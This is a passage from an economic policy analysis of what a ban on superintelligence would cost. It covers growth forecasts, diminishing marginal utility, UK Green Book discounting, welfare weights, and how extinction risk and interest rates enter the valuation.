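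For a temporary halt, the relevant number is the value of bringing takeoff forward by a year. At an 8% discount rate, Sytsma puts the median at 0.6 of a year's GDP, the 5th percentile at 0.2 and the 95th at 3.8. The median is 0.7 at a 5% discount rate and 0.4 at 12%.

This overstates the cost of delay. Sytsma shifts the whole path of output by a year, which counts ordinary growth as well as growth from agents. The same method would give a cost of about 0.2 times GDP for an economy growing at a steady 2% without AI. Sytsma also converts the 0.6 to 5% of GDP a month and concludes that a safety measure causing a delay of about 24 months would use up the 1.2 times GDP that justifies Tool World. But a two-year delay can't cost as much as going without agents until 2045. Sytsma is comparing a median across runs with a very cautious planner's valuation, which is on a different scale.

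An analyst could not use any of these totals directly as the cost of a ban, because Sytsma makes several assumptions that push them up:

- Autonomous agents are certain to arrive, and they are safe. With a 40% chance of arrival, the 2.8 would fall to roughly 1.1.
- There is only one economy, so a country that bans agents cannot import anything that foreign agents make or discover. If it lost only 60% of the gain, the 1.1 would fall to about 0.7.
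- Agents are perfect substitutes for workers, which rules out the weak links that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.
- Tools help nobody except researchers, so Tool World ends up only 3% richer than a world with no AI. If permitted AI also made nurses and accountants more productive, the gap would shrink.

Sytsma acknowledges most of this and calls the result an upper bound. Sytsma also grades the report's inputs, and gives the lowest grade, "pure speculation", to the takeoff date, the speed at which agents multiply and their effect on how hard ideas are to find. But the upper bound holds only within the ranges Sytsma chose, and AI could be more productive than those ranges allow.

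The report's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. It gives the 2045 ratio as three, 3.55, 3.6 and "nearly four", and the growth lead in economies where agents dominate research as 15, 25 and 30 points. The upper limit on an agent's research productivity is 10 on one page and 20 on another. The equation for ideas, as printed, implies that discoveries get easier as knowledge accumulates, but according to the explanation beside it they get harder. These inconsistencies don't show that the simulations are wrong, but an official who wanted to rely on them should ask for the code.

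### Low estimates, explosive growth and the economists in between

Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024. He looked at the tasks that AI seemed able to do at the time, judged that most were of little value or could not yet be reliably automated, and concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method with more optimistic inputs and got 0.5 to 1.3 points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's review.

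AI systems can do far more now than in 2024, so Acemoglu's figure is mainly of historical interest. It was also not an estimate of what superintelligence would add. Both calculations concern AI that a narrow ban would leave legal, so they belong in the permitted path, where a higher number reduces the estimate of growth forgone under the ban.

At the other end, Tom Davidson in 2021 gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They put the odds at about even by 2100 if such AI exists, and list regulation among the things that could prevent it. Jones and Tonetti count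 Epoch AI, the research group that built the GATE growth model, among those who see explosive growth as possible.

The 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave forecasts much nearer the low end. Their median forecast for US growth is 2.5% a year, both for the late 2020s and for the late 2040s. Most official forecasts for the late 2020s are somewhat lower, at around 2%. When asked to assume the "rapid progress" world, the economists raised their forecast for the late 2040s only to 3.5%, while AI policy researchers and staff at AI companies forecast 5.3%. Even the economists' typical upper estimate, which they gave a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, was 7%.

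A growth rate of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists expect overall, $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Forecasting Research Institute researchers report that the economists most often pointed to earlier technologies to explain why the effect would not be larger. Many cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of chips and power, or noted that people leaving work would reduce GDP.

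The next table compares the size of an economy after twenty years at each growth rate with its size after twenty years at 2%. For the Acemoglu and Aghion–Bunel estimates, the growth rate is 2% plus the extra productivity growth in each estimate.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth a year | Size after 20 years (2% growth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 2.07% | 1.01 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 2.5–3.3% | 1.10–1.29 |
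| Surveyed economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 1.34 |
| Autonomous agents, median RAND simulation | 4.6% | 1.65 |
| Surveyed AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 1.89 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 128 |

The survey suggests that people at the bottom of this table, where growth is fastest, differ from those at the top mainly over what a given level of AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI will be. For growth in 2030, disagreement about economic effects accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts, and disagreement about capabilities for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that differing expectations of AI's capabilities were the main source of disagreement. Even if the analyst had a perfect forecast of AI's abilities, most of the dispute over growth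 would remain.

That finding has limits. The scenarios bundled many abilities together, so two economists who both pictured rapid progress may have imagined quite different machines. The survey's designers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data they were shown. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of this year's advances. In a separate panel that month, people gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts hardly changed.

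The choice between these growth rates therefore depends mostly on economics. Acemoglu fixed the list of tasks that AI can do, so its effect on growth ends once firms have automated them. Erdil and Besiroglu let the list grow to cover nearly all work and assume that machines can fully replace people. Jones and Tonetti also let the list grow, but in their model any tasks that remain slow hold back the rest. The surveyed economists mostly accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that firms, power grids and governments will absorb it quickly. An analyst has to take a position on each of these points or assign probabilities to several positions.

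Growth data are not yet enough to choose among them. The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and productivity by about 1%. This is already evidence against Jones and Tonetti's fast case, in which income per person was growing by 4.2% a year at the start of the simulation in 2020, but it is weak evidence about a later acceleration. In their slower case, growth follows the same path for the next 75 years whether it eventually explodes or fades to almost nothing.

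## Why a very large gain is worth less than its money total

Even a perfect forecast of income with and without transformative AI would not show how much better off AI would make people. An extra £1,000 a year matters more to someone who spends £15,000 than to someone who spends £150,000. As a country becomes several times richer, each further pound does less good than the one before.

Ordinary present-value sums ignore this, because they value every pound received in a given year equally. That makes no difference for the washing-machine valves, since the rule leaves total consumption almost unchanged. Transformative AI would bring a non-marginal change, meaning one large enough to alter total consumption, so these sums would no longer measure welfare correctly.

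*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, lists what must be true for a present value to be meaningful. A project ten times as big must be worth ten times as much, and two projects together must be worth the sum of their separate values. The analyst must also be able to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Freeman and Groom mention "catastrophic AI" disruption as a possible exception to the probability requirement, but warn that people often claim not to know probabilities that are merely hard to estimate.

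### The value of an extra pound

Economists usually describe the falling value of money with a constant-elasticity utility function, which converts a person's consumption, *c*, into welfare:

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\mu}}{1-\mu} \quad (\mu \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \ln c \quad (\mu = 1)$$

The higher the elasticity of marginal utility, μ, the faster an extra pound loses value as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much if μ is 1, 42% as much if it is 1.25 and a quarter as much if it is 2. The UK Treasury has long used a μ of 1 for discounting. Freeman and Groom put the most likely range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25.

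Suppose consumption per person rises 3.5-fold, which is close to the average lead in output for an economy with autonomous agents in RAND's simulations. If today's consumption is 1, the money gain is 2.5. At a μ of 2, utility rises from −1 to −0.29, a gain of 0.71. At today's level, a small increase in consumption raises utility by the same amount, so the gain is worth 0.71 of a year's current consumption, less than a third of the money total.

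| Consumption rises to | Money gain | Value at μ = 1 | Value at μ = 1.25 | Value at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times today's | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 3.5 times | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 100 times | 99 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| Without limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 | 1 |

For any μ above 1, the value of even unlimited riches is capped at 1/(μ − 1) times today's annual consumption for each year people enjoy them. At a μ of 2, a hundredfold increase in consumption already reaches 99% of that cap. At a μ of exactly 1 there is no cap, but each doubling of consumption adds only 0.69 times today's annual consumption, however much money it takes. The infinite income in Jones and Tonetti's fast case therefore has a finite value at a μ of 1.25, and whether growth would be very fast or explosive matters much less than it would if gains were counted in money.

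The ceiling comes from a formula economists fitted to today's incomes, and nobody has observed a population a hundred times richer. The ceiling also applies to each person separately, so a larger population could still raise total welfare. The formula treats growth as more of the same kind of consumption, so it might undervalue a cure for dementia that AI made possible, which no amount of money can buy at present.

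Valuing gains separately and then adding them up can give a total above the ceiling. Suppose ten government departments each find that AI would raise consumption by 25% of today's level in their own field. At a μ of 2, each gain is worth 0.2 on its own, so the departments report a total of 2.0, even though no increase can be worth more than 1. Together, the gains raise consumption to 3.5 times today's level, and that increase is worth only 0.71. Freeman and Groom also warn that departments working alone can make the opposite mistake and miss benefits that arise only when their projects combine.

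### The scaling test and its threshold

In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom test how far the ordinary method goes wrong. They imagine a project that gives each person £1 in ten years. Consumption per person is £25,000 now and would rise to £30,535 by then without the project. They calculate the most that people should be willing to pay for the project today, then repeat the calculation with larger benefits. If present values worked at every scale, people should be willing to pay 10,000 times as much for a benefit 10,000 times as large.

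| Benefit scaled up | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 1,000 times | 984 | 969 | 956 | 945 |
| 10,000 times | 8,550 | 7,583 | 6,873 | 6,319 |

The bottom row describes a benefit of £10,000 a person, about a third of consumption at the time. At a μ of 2, it is worth only 6,319 times as much as the £1 benefit. An analyst who still used a discount rate would need 9.09% a year to get the right answer, instead of the usual 4.5% for that μ.

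Part of the shortfall arises because the project makes people richer, so the last pounds they gain matter less to them. This alone would reduce the 10,000 to about 7,500. The rest arises because paying for the project makes people poorer today, so each pound they pay matters more. If growth would arrive without such a payment, only the first reduction applies.

To find out when this matters in practice, Freeman and Groom calculate how large a benefit must be before the ordinary method overstates a project's value by more than 10%. The benefit has to exceed 19.4% of future consumption at a μ of 0.5, or 5.6% at a μ of 2. Assuming 45 million adults who each consume £30,535, they put the 5.6% at "around £77 trillion a year". They conclude that even transformational projects are unlikely to make the method inaccurate enough to affect most government decisions. An expert on their panel who had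 appraised such projects agreed.

But £77 trillion is 1,000 times too high, as multiplying their own inputs shows:

$$45{,}000{,}000 \times £30{,}535 \times 0.056 \approx £77 \text{ billion}$$

A benefit of £77 trillion would be £1.7 million for every adult. With the recommended μ of 1.25, the same test gives a threshold of about 8.4% of consumption, or £115 billion a year.

Very few projects bring in £77 billion a year, so the correction hardly matters for a railway or a hospital programme, but it matters a great deal for transformative AI. An official who trusted the printed figure would think ordinary discounting safe even if AI tripled the consumption of those 45 million adults, which would add about £2.7 trillion a year. Much smaller gains cross the corrected threshold. After ten years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year, the rate surveyed economists expect under rapid AI progress, would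 be 16% larger than one growing at 2%. At 4.6%, the rate in RAND's median simulation with autonomous agents, it would be 29% larger.

Applying the test to the 3.5-fold rise shows how large the error can be. The extra consumption in year ten would be about £76,300 a person. At a μ of 2, the ordinary method gives this a present value of £48,700, which is nearly twice what the person consumes today and more than they could pay. The most they should be willing to pay is about £8,900. At a μ of 1.25, the present value is £56,600 and the most they should be willing to pay is £14,500.

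### Explicit welfare analysis

Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury use explicit welfare analysis instead of discount rates for transformational projects, even though they think the problem of scale is rare. They reason that such projects may run for generations, change course as governments learn more, affect some regions much more than others and even alter the economy's growth rate. Their survey asked whether transformational projects should have a special discount rate. Of the 74 people who answered, 57% opposed one and 27% supported one. One respondent wanted the Treasury to change how it values such projects, "not change the discount rate applied to time itself".

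This recommendation may not have become British policy. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026.

A ban on superintelligence is an unusual transformational project because it would prevent a transformation. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book defines transformational change as radical, permanent and qualitative, often with self-reinforcing effects. The economic change that the ban would prevent fits this definition, so the analyst still has to compare two very different levels of income.

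For the forgone gain, this means converting consumption on each path into welfare before subtracting. In the earlier starting case, income was 100 today, and the ban gave up a 40% chance of an income of 250 instead of 150 in 2045, an expected loss of 40 in money. If people consume the same share of income on both paths, the loss in today's terms is 20 at a μ of 1, 17 at 1.25 and 11 at 2. These figures already account for people being richer in 2045 even under the ban, so the analyst must not adjust for that again through the discount rate.

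However, the share of income that people consume may well differ, because an economy growing very fast may put much of its output into computer chips and power stations. That investment counts in GDP immediately, but it raises welfare only when it leads to something people can use. An assessment based on output would therefore overstate the early gains from AI and could understate the later ones.

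The analyst also has to convert each scenario into welfare before averaging across scenarios. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of multiplying consumption by 1.5 and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 21.5. The average multiple is again 3.5, so the expected money gain is 2.5 times the starting level of consumption.

| Method | Value of the gain at μ = 1.25 |
|---|---|
| Average the money gains | 2.5 |
| Average consumption, then convert to welfare | 1.08 |
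| Convert each outcome to welfare, then average | 0.56 |

Only the last method is right. The unlikely boom accounts for 82% of the average money gain but only 38% of the welfare gain. RAND's average also comes disproportionately from unlikely, very large gains, so converting only that average to welfare would still overstate the cost of a ban.

A large loss, by contrast, matters more than its money total. At a μ of 2, doubling someone's consumption for a year is worth half a year's current consumption, while halving it does harm valued at a full year's. A ban that took away AI services people already rely on would therefore do more harm per pound than one that stopped them from becoming richer, and so would an AI disaster that left survivors poor.

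### What GDP leaves out

UK officials treat economic output, the goods and services people buy and sell, as only part of social value. Much of what AI provides could fall outside economic output. Someone who gets sound legal advice from a free AI model instead of paying a solicitor £200 is better off, but the fee disappears from GDP. If superintelligence made many services nearly free, the GDP forgone under a ban would understate what people lose.

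The same is true of health. GDP includes the price of a new drug but not the value to patients of being well, and a cheap cure may lower GDP by reducing spending on hospital care. The UK government instructs officials to value health in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. An analyst could multiply the number of these years that a ban would delay or prevent by the official value of each. To avoid double counting, the analyst would then have to exclude any part of the income forecast that already reflects patients' willingness to pay for the cure.

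Lost work, by contrast, could reduce wellbeing. According to the UK government, wellbeing studies find that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after accounting for their lower income. Officials can measure this in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If transformative AI put three million people out of work and each lost half a point (both numbers are invented), the loss would be 1.5 million WELLBYs a year. If a ban prevented that loss, the analysis would count it as a benefit of the ban. However, people who no longer needed to work might enjoy the free time, which GDP also leaves out.

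A standard British assumption could hide this effect. Officials normally assume that a policy does not raise the total supply of labour, because anyone it puts into a job would otherwise have had another. They need compelling evidence, and the approval of their department's chief economist, to assume anything else. The rule stops departments from exaggerating the jobs their projects create. But when the baseline may include mass unemployment, the rule would exclude one of the main things people fear from AI.

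### When the gain goes mostly to owners of capital

If machines do most of the work, most of the income may go to their owners. The UK government says that when a firm becomes more productive, its workers, suppliers and customers may also benefit, as may the public through taxes. A British assessment would not count profits that go to shareholders in California, because they live abroad.

Among residents, officials can use welfare weights to give a pound more value when it goes to someone poorer. In the February 2026 Green Book, the formula is:

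$$\text{Weight of a group} = \left(\frac{\text{median income of the population}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

Officials first adjust the incomes for household size, and they must show weighted and unweighted results together. Freeman and Groom find that departments use the weights inconsistently and recommend making them routine. They would also lower the exponent from 1.3 to 1.25 to match their value of μ, which would give someone with half another person's income 2.4 times the weight.

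The next table applies the current formula to a gain of £100 billion a year, with invented incomes and shares.

| Group | Income (median = 1) | Weight | Gain if owners get most | Gain if widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | 4 | 0.165 | £80bn | £20bn |
| Middle-income households | 1 | 1 | £15bn | £50bn |
| Low-income households | 0.5 | 2.46 | £5bn | £30bn |
| Weighted total | | | £40.5bn | £127bn |

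A gain of £100 billion is worth about three times as much when it is widely shared. An American assessment would not show this in its headline figure, because the 2023 circular's extra weight for gains to poorer people no longer applies.

Welfare weights also assume small changes, since the analyst normally bases them on incomes before the policy. Suppose everyone starts with the same income and AI raises average consumption to 3.5 times its initial level, but one person in ten gets the entire increase. Everyone's weight is 1, so the weighted gain is the full 2.5 times initial consumption. If the analyst instead converts each group's consumption into welfare, using a μ of 1.25, the gain is worth 0.22, compared with 1.08 if everyone shared it equally.

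How widely people share the gain depends on politics as well as technology. If the government taxed AI profits and paid the money out to everyone, the forgone gain could be close to 1.08, but without such taxes it could be close to 0.22. Both figures come from the same growth forecast, so an analyst estimating the forgone gain also has to forecast what tax policy would be without the ban.

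## Discounting gains that would change the growth rate

Converting income into welfare accounts for how rich people would be when AI's gains arrived, but not for how long they would have to wait. Governments use a discount rate to adjust for the wait. Most of a permanent ban's costs would fall decades from now, so the choice of rate can affect the result as much as the growth forecast.

### The official rates

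American and British officials use real discount rates, which exclude inflation. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, US agencies run each analysis twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 7% is an estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment in the United States. It suits rules that displace private investment, because the country loses that return. The 3% is roughly what long-term US government bonds paid after inflation over the previous 30 years, and represents the return savers accept for putting off consumption. A superintelligence ban would stop investors from building some data centres and leave households with less to consume later, so neither rate is obviously right.

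The Biden administration repeated the bond calculation for its 2023 version and got a discount rate of 2%, because yields had fallen. Agencies now use 3% and 7% again.

Britain stopped basing its discount rates on investment returns in 2003, as HM Treasury explains in the background to its latest review of discounting. It switched to "social time preference", which starts from how much society values consumption now compared with consumption later. Until this autumn, the resulting rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

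In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate starting at 3% and a separate, lower schedule for "social insurance" projects, which pay off in disasters. The government adopted the 3% starting rate. Ministers say in HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) that the cut will strengthen the case for transformational projects. The Treasury published its formal response with the updated Green Book on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York reports that ministers also promised to review the rate every five years. Ministers did not accept every recommendation in full, so the social insurance schedule and the later steps of the standard schedule may not be in force.

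| Rate | 100 due in 20 years counts today as | 100 due in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Circular A-4, 2003) | 26 | 0.1 |
| 3% (Circular A-4, 2003) | 55 | 5.2 |
| 2% (rescinded 2023 version, held constant) | 67 | 13.8 |
| 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% (Green Book until October 2026) | 50 | 5.1 |
| 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% (2026 review, standard projects) | 55 | 7.8 |
| 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% (2026 review, social insurance) | 74 | 33.9 |

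An American analyst who follows the instructions would report two values for a loss a century away, one 45 times the other. Freeman and Groom want British officials to stop testing alternative discount rates altogether. They argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that officials should separately report the undiscounted effects of projects that affect later generations.

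### Why the British rate falls over time

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, so nobody knows the right discount rate to use. Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. An analyst should average the present values at the two rates, rather than average the rates themselves to get 3%. A pound due in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than 1p at 5%. The average is 19p, equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.7%. Over 20 years, the equivalent rate is 2.6%. It moves closer to 1% over longer periods because the present value at 5% becomes a negligible part of the average.

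Freeman and Groom tested this argument on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. A larger decline depends on the possibility that growth will settle into a different long-run pattern, and many people who answered their survey expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. Based on this evidence, they recommend a discount rate that falls by 0.75 percentage points over about 100 years.

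Transformative AI would change the pattern in the other direction, toward faster growth. Adding a 10% chance of explosive growth to the forecast can lower the present value of a guaranteed payment by at most a tenth, because the payment's value in the other futures, which have a combined probability of 90%, is unchanged. The official discount schedule is therefore fairly robust for a pension or a flood wall, but it is a poor guide to the forgone gains from AI, because those gains exist only in the futures where growth is fast.

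Errors in a rate compound, and after 125 years Freeman and Groom would abandon discount rates for explicit welfare analysis.

### The Ramsey rule

The British rates come from the Ramsey rule, a formula for how much less a pound is worth to people who will be richer. Suppose someone consumes *c₀* this year and *c₁* next year. With the utility function used earlier, an extra pound adds *c₀*^(−μ) to welfare this year and *c₁*^(−μ) next year. The analyst also reduces next year's welfare by a small percentage, δ, simply because it comes later. This is pure time preference. In today's money, next year's pound is therefore worth:

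$$\frac{1}{1+r} = \frac{1}{1+\delta}\left(\frac{c_1}{c_0}\right)^{-\mu} = \frac{1}{(1+\delta)(1+g)^{\mu}}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. When the rates are small, multiplying these terms gives nearly the same answer as adding them:

$$r \approx \delta + \mu g$$

HM Treasury added a term, *L*, for catastrophic risk. Before October, it used 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ, 2% for growth and 1% for *L*, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%.

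Freeman and Groom changed most of these. They cut growth to 1.5%, which is closer to recent experience and official forecasts, and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare disasters such as very deep recessions. People who fear hard times want savings to fall back on, so they accept a lower return on a safe investment. This gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, their survey and other countries' practice, they rounded it to 2% for a safe project and added 1% for risk. They warn against taking the formula too literally, since it simplifies what a government cares about.

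American agencies that use discount rates of 3% and 7% base them on the returns that past investors earned, not on such a formula. Nothing in the calculation would lead their analysts to change the rate when they forecast an economic boom.

### The growth forecast has to enter the rate

Discount rates from the Green Book assume growth of 1.5% or 2% a year, while estimates of the gains from AI assume fast growth. An assessment that uses both is inconsistent, because it estimates the gains as if people will be several times richer when they receive them, but discounts those gains as if the same people will be hardly any richer.

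In RAND's simulations, an economy with autonomous AI agents grew by an average of 5.8% a year. If consumption per person grew at that rate, the earlier Green Book formula would give a discount rate of 7.3% (0.5% + 5.8% + 1%) instead of 3.5%. A pound due in 20 years would then be worth 24p today instead of 50p.

| Growth in consumption per person | Rate, earlier parameters | £1 due in 20 years | Rate, 2026 review's parameters | £1 due in 20 years |
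|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 50p | 3.5% | 50p |
| 3.5% | 5% | 38p | 5.4% | 35p |
| 5.8% | 7.3% | 24p | 8.25% | 20p |
| 30% | 31.5% | 0.4p | 38.5% | 0.15p |

Every rate in the table includes 1% for risk, and at 30% growth the simple sum is only approximate. The important difference between the two sets of parameters is the review's higher μ, which makes its rate rise faster with growth.

Using the wrong rate can also produce absurd totals. If a gain grows by 5.8% a year and is discounted at 3%, each year's gain has a higher present value than the one before, so a permanent ban would have an infinite cost. A rate from the Ramsey rule avoids this problem when μ is at least 1 and δ is positive, because it then always exceeds the growth rate.

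Using the boom's growth to set the discount rate is still not quite right, because the gain is large enough to change how rich people are. Suppose consumption is 100 today. After 20 years it would be 149 with 2% growth and 309 with 5.8% growth, so the gain from AI in that year is 160. The next table shows the value of this gain under the earlier parameters.

| Method | Present value of the gain |
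|---|---|
| Discount 160 at 3.5% | 81 |
| Discount 160 at 7.3% | 39 |
| Convert both paths to welfare, then discount the difference at 1.5% (δ and *L* only) | 54 |
| Convert both paths to welfare, then discount the difference at 7.3% | 18 |

The gain is worth 54. Discounting at 3.5% values every extra pound as if it went to someone consuming 149, and discounting at 7.3% values it as if that person already consumed 309. The first pounds of the gain go to someone consuming 149 and the last to someone consuming almost 309, so the correct value lies between the values those two rates give.

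The bottom row counts diminishing utility twice, because the welfare figures already adjust for people being richer and the term μ*g* in the discount rate adjusts for it again. This mistake is easy to make when one team produces the welfare figures and another applies the official rate, and it cuts the estimated cost of a ban by two-thirds. Someone who wanted to make a ban look expensive could make the opposite mistake in the top row by leaving the adjustment out.

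Health needs separate treatment. The earlier Green Book discounted it at only 1.5%, on the grounds that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money each year and discount it like everything else. They say this makes no material difference if the money value of health grows by 2% a year. With transformative AI, the difference could be large. Suppose a ban delays a medical treatment that would be worth £100 at today's incomes and would arrive in 20 years. Suppose also that growth is 5.8% a year and officials discount at 7.3%. If they assume the value of health rises with income, the treatment is worth £75 today. If they assume it still grows by 2% a year, the treatment is worth £36. Officials therefore need to base the value of health and the discount rate on the same growth forecast.

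Most analysts will not be sure that the boom is coming. With a 40% chance of 5.8% growth and a 60% chance of 2%, a pound that arrives in both cases counts as 40p on average, while a pound that arrives only in the boom counts as 24p when it arrives. Averaging the growth rates first and using a single discount rate would hide this difference, which matters because the costs and benefits of a ban fall mostly in different futures.

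### Is a ban social insurance?

Some public spending does most of its good when much else has gone wrong. Freeman and Groom cite pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures that avert the largest attacks. They would discount such projects at 1.5% instead of 3%, but only if the Treasury accepts that the case is exceptional.

Under the Ramsey rule, if a disaster halves consumption, a pound received afterwards is worth more than a pound today, even after discounting for the delay. With the earlier parameters, a pound due in 20 years in such a future is worth £1.48 today, whereas a uniform 3.5% discount rate would value it at 50p.

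A supporter of a ban could reasonably claim the lower rate. By preventing a disaster, the ban would partly benefit people who would otherwise survive one in poverty. Its costs would fall mainly in futures where AI would have made everyone rich, and would be smallest where AI would have achieved little. A vaccine stockpile, by contrast, costs taxpayers money whether or not a pandemic comes.

On the same reasoning, the forgone gains should be discounted at more than 3%. A project's beta measures how much its benefits rise and fall with total consumption. At a beta of 1, they move in proportion. Freeman and Groom put the beta of the average British public project at about 0.4 to 0.5 and add 1 percentage point to the discount rate for that risk. Scaled up to a beta of 1, the addition would be about 2.2 points, making the rate 4.2%. A pound due in 20 years would then be valued at 44p if it came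 from AI growth, compared with 74p if it came from social insurance. The beta of AI's gains could be well above 1. But this adjustment is an alternative to valuing each future at its own rate, and doing both would count the same risk twice.

The claim has a weakness, though, because the review's argument depends on there being poor survivors. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left for whom a pound was especially valuable. In that case, the ban would preserve the ordinary lives people would otherwise have led, at whatever income they had.

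Survivors might not be poor by today's standards either, since the danger and the growth would come from the same technology. If AI tripled consumption and a disaster then halved it, people would still be 50% richer than they are now. A pound received 20 years from now in that future would be valued at 49p today, almost the same as in an economy growing normally.

AI could also provide insurance, because some of the gains lost under a ban would have come during disasters. For example, a system that could design a vaccine within days would be most valuable in a pandemic. The size of this loss depends on whether the AI that remained legal could do the same work.

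Even if the Treasury accepted the claim, the result might not help supporters of a ban, because the review's schedule applies to a project's costs as well as its benefits. £100 of growth lost in year 50 counts as £25 under the standard schedule and £52 under the social insurance schedule. The change would roughly double both the ban's cost in that year and the value of the disasters it prevented then. If the danger comes before most of the growth, as Jones expects, the lower rate would increase the cost more than the benefit. Discounting costs and benefits separately would be fairer.

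Explicit welfare analysis would avoid this argument. If the Treasury insists on a discount rate for a transformational project, Freeman and Groom would keep the risk-free part of the rate at its standard level and allow a different risk premium only where evidence supports it.

### Why the risk of extinction cannot be a constant

According to Freeman and Groom, the earlier guidance used a single 1% *L* term to cover existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, without saying how much was for each. If the whole 1% were the annual chance of human extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century.

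Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but redefine it as an allowance for risk, because most public projects bring the most benefit when society is already doing well. Under an older result, the Arrow–Lind theorem, governments could ignore such risk because they spread it over so many projects and people. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes the theorem hard to defend. Their estimates of the allowance range from 0.5%, using a welfare model, to 1.9%, using stock market returns, and the 1% is a judgement between the two. They would remove individual mortality from the rate and account for obsolescence by reducing the expected benefits.

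Extinction therefore has to be accounted for separately. The review's adjustment for rare disasters can't be used for this, because it lowers the safe discount rate to reflect that savings are more valuable to people who survive a disaster. Extinction would make savings worthless, which raises the rate.

In any case, extinction risk does not belong in a constant discount rate when the policy is meant to change that risk. Suppose humanity's yearly risk of extinction is 0.5% without a ban and 0.1% with one. Its chance of surviving 20 years is then 90.5% without the ban and 98% with it. An analyst who uses a fixed *L* of 1% applies a survival chance of 82% to both paths, so the calculation leaves out the ban's effect on survival, which is the main reason for having it.

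The analyst should give each path its own chance of survival instead:

$$\text{Net gain from the ban} = \sum_{t} \frac{S_t^{\text{ban}}\,u(c_t^{\text{ban}}) - S_t^{\text{free}}\,u(c_t^{\text{free}})}{(1+\delta)^t}$$

*S* is the chance that humanity is still alive in year *t*, *c* is consumption per person and δ is pure time preference. The discount rate no longer includes *L*. An analyst who cut the forgone gains by a tenth for a 10% chance of extinction, and then discounted them at a rate that included extinction risk, would count that risk twice.

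This formula also works when the risk varies from year to year. If AI brings a single 10% chance of extinction in year 5 and none afterwards, all gains after year 5 lose a tenth of their value. With a constant risk of 1% a year, gains 100 years away lose 63%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the risk over the next decade but value distant gains very differently, if one expects a single dangerous transition and the other expects permanent danger.

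Unlike ordinary discounting, the formula needs a zero point for welfare. At a μ of 2, the utility function used so far gives today's consumption a value of −1, so if extinction counts as 0, it would come out as better than survival. The analyst has to decide how much better it is to be alive at a given income than dead, and add a constant to the function to reflect that.

### What interest rates may reveal

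If growth expectations help to determine interest rates, an analyst might also be able to use the Ramsey rule in reverse, to infer from bond prices what investors expect AI to do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in their 2023 paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Either belief should push up real interest rates.

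The economists compared bond yields with growth forecasts in a number of countries and found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. Because real rates were low at the time, the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates.

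British yields are still not high. The figures in Freeman and Groom come from the Bank of England's curve for June 2026, which uses government bonds that compensate investors for inflation:

| Years to repayment | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real yield a year | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

These are averages over each bond's whole life. Comparing one bond with the next gives the rate for the years in between, which is about 2.7% for years 11 to 20 and 1.4% for years 31 to 40. An investor who expected explosive growth by the 2050s would be unlikely to lend at 1.4% for that decade.

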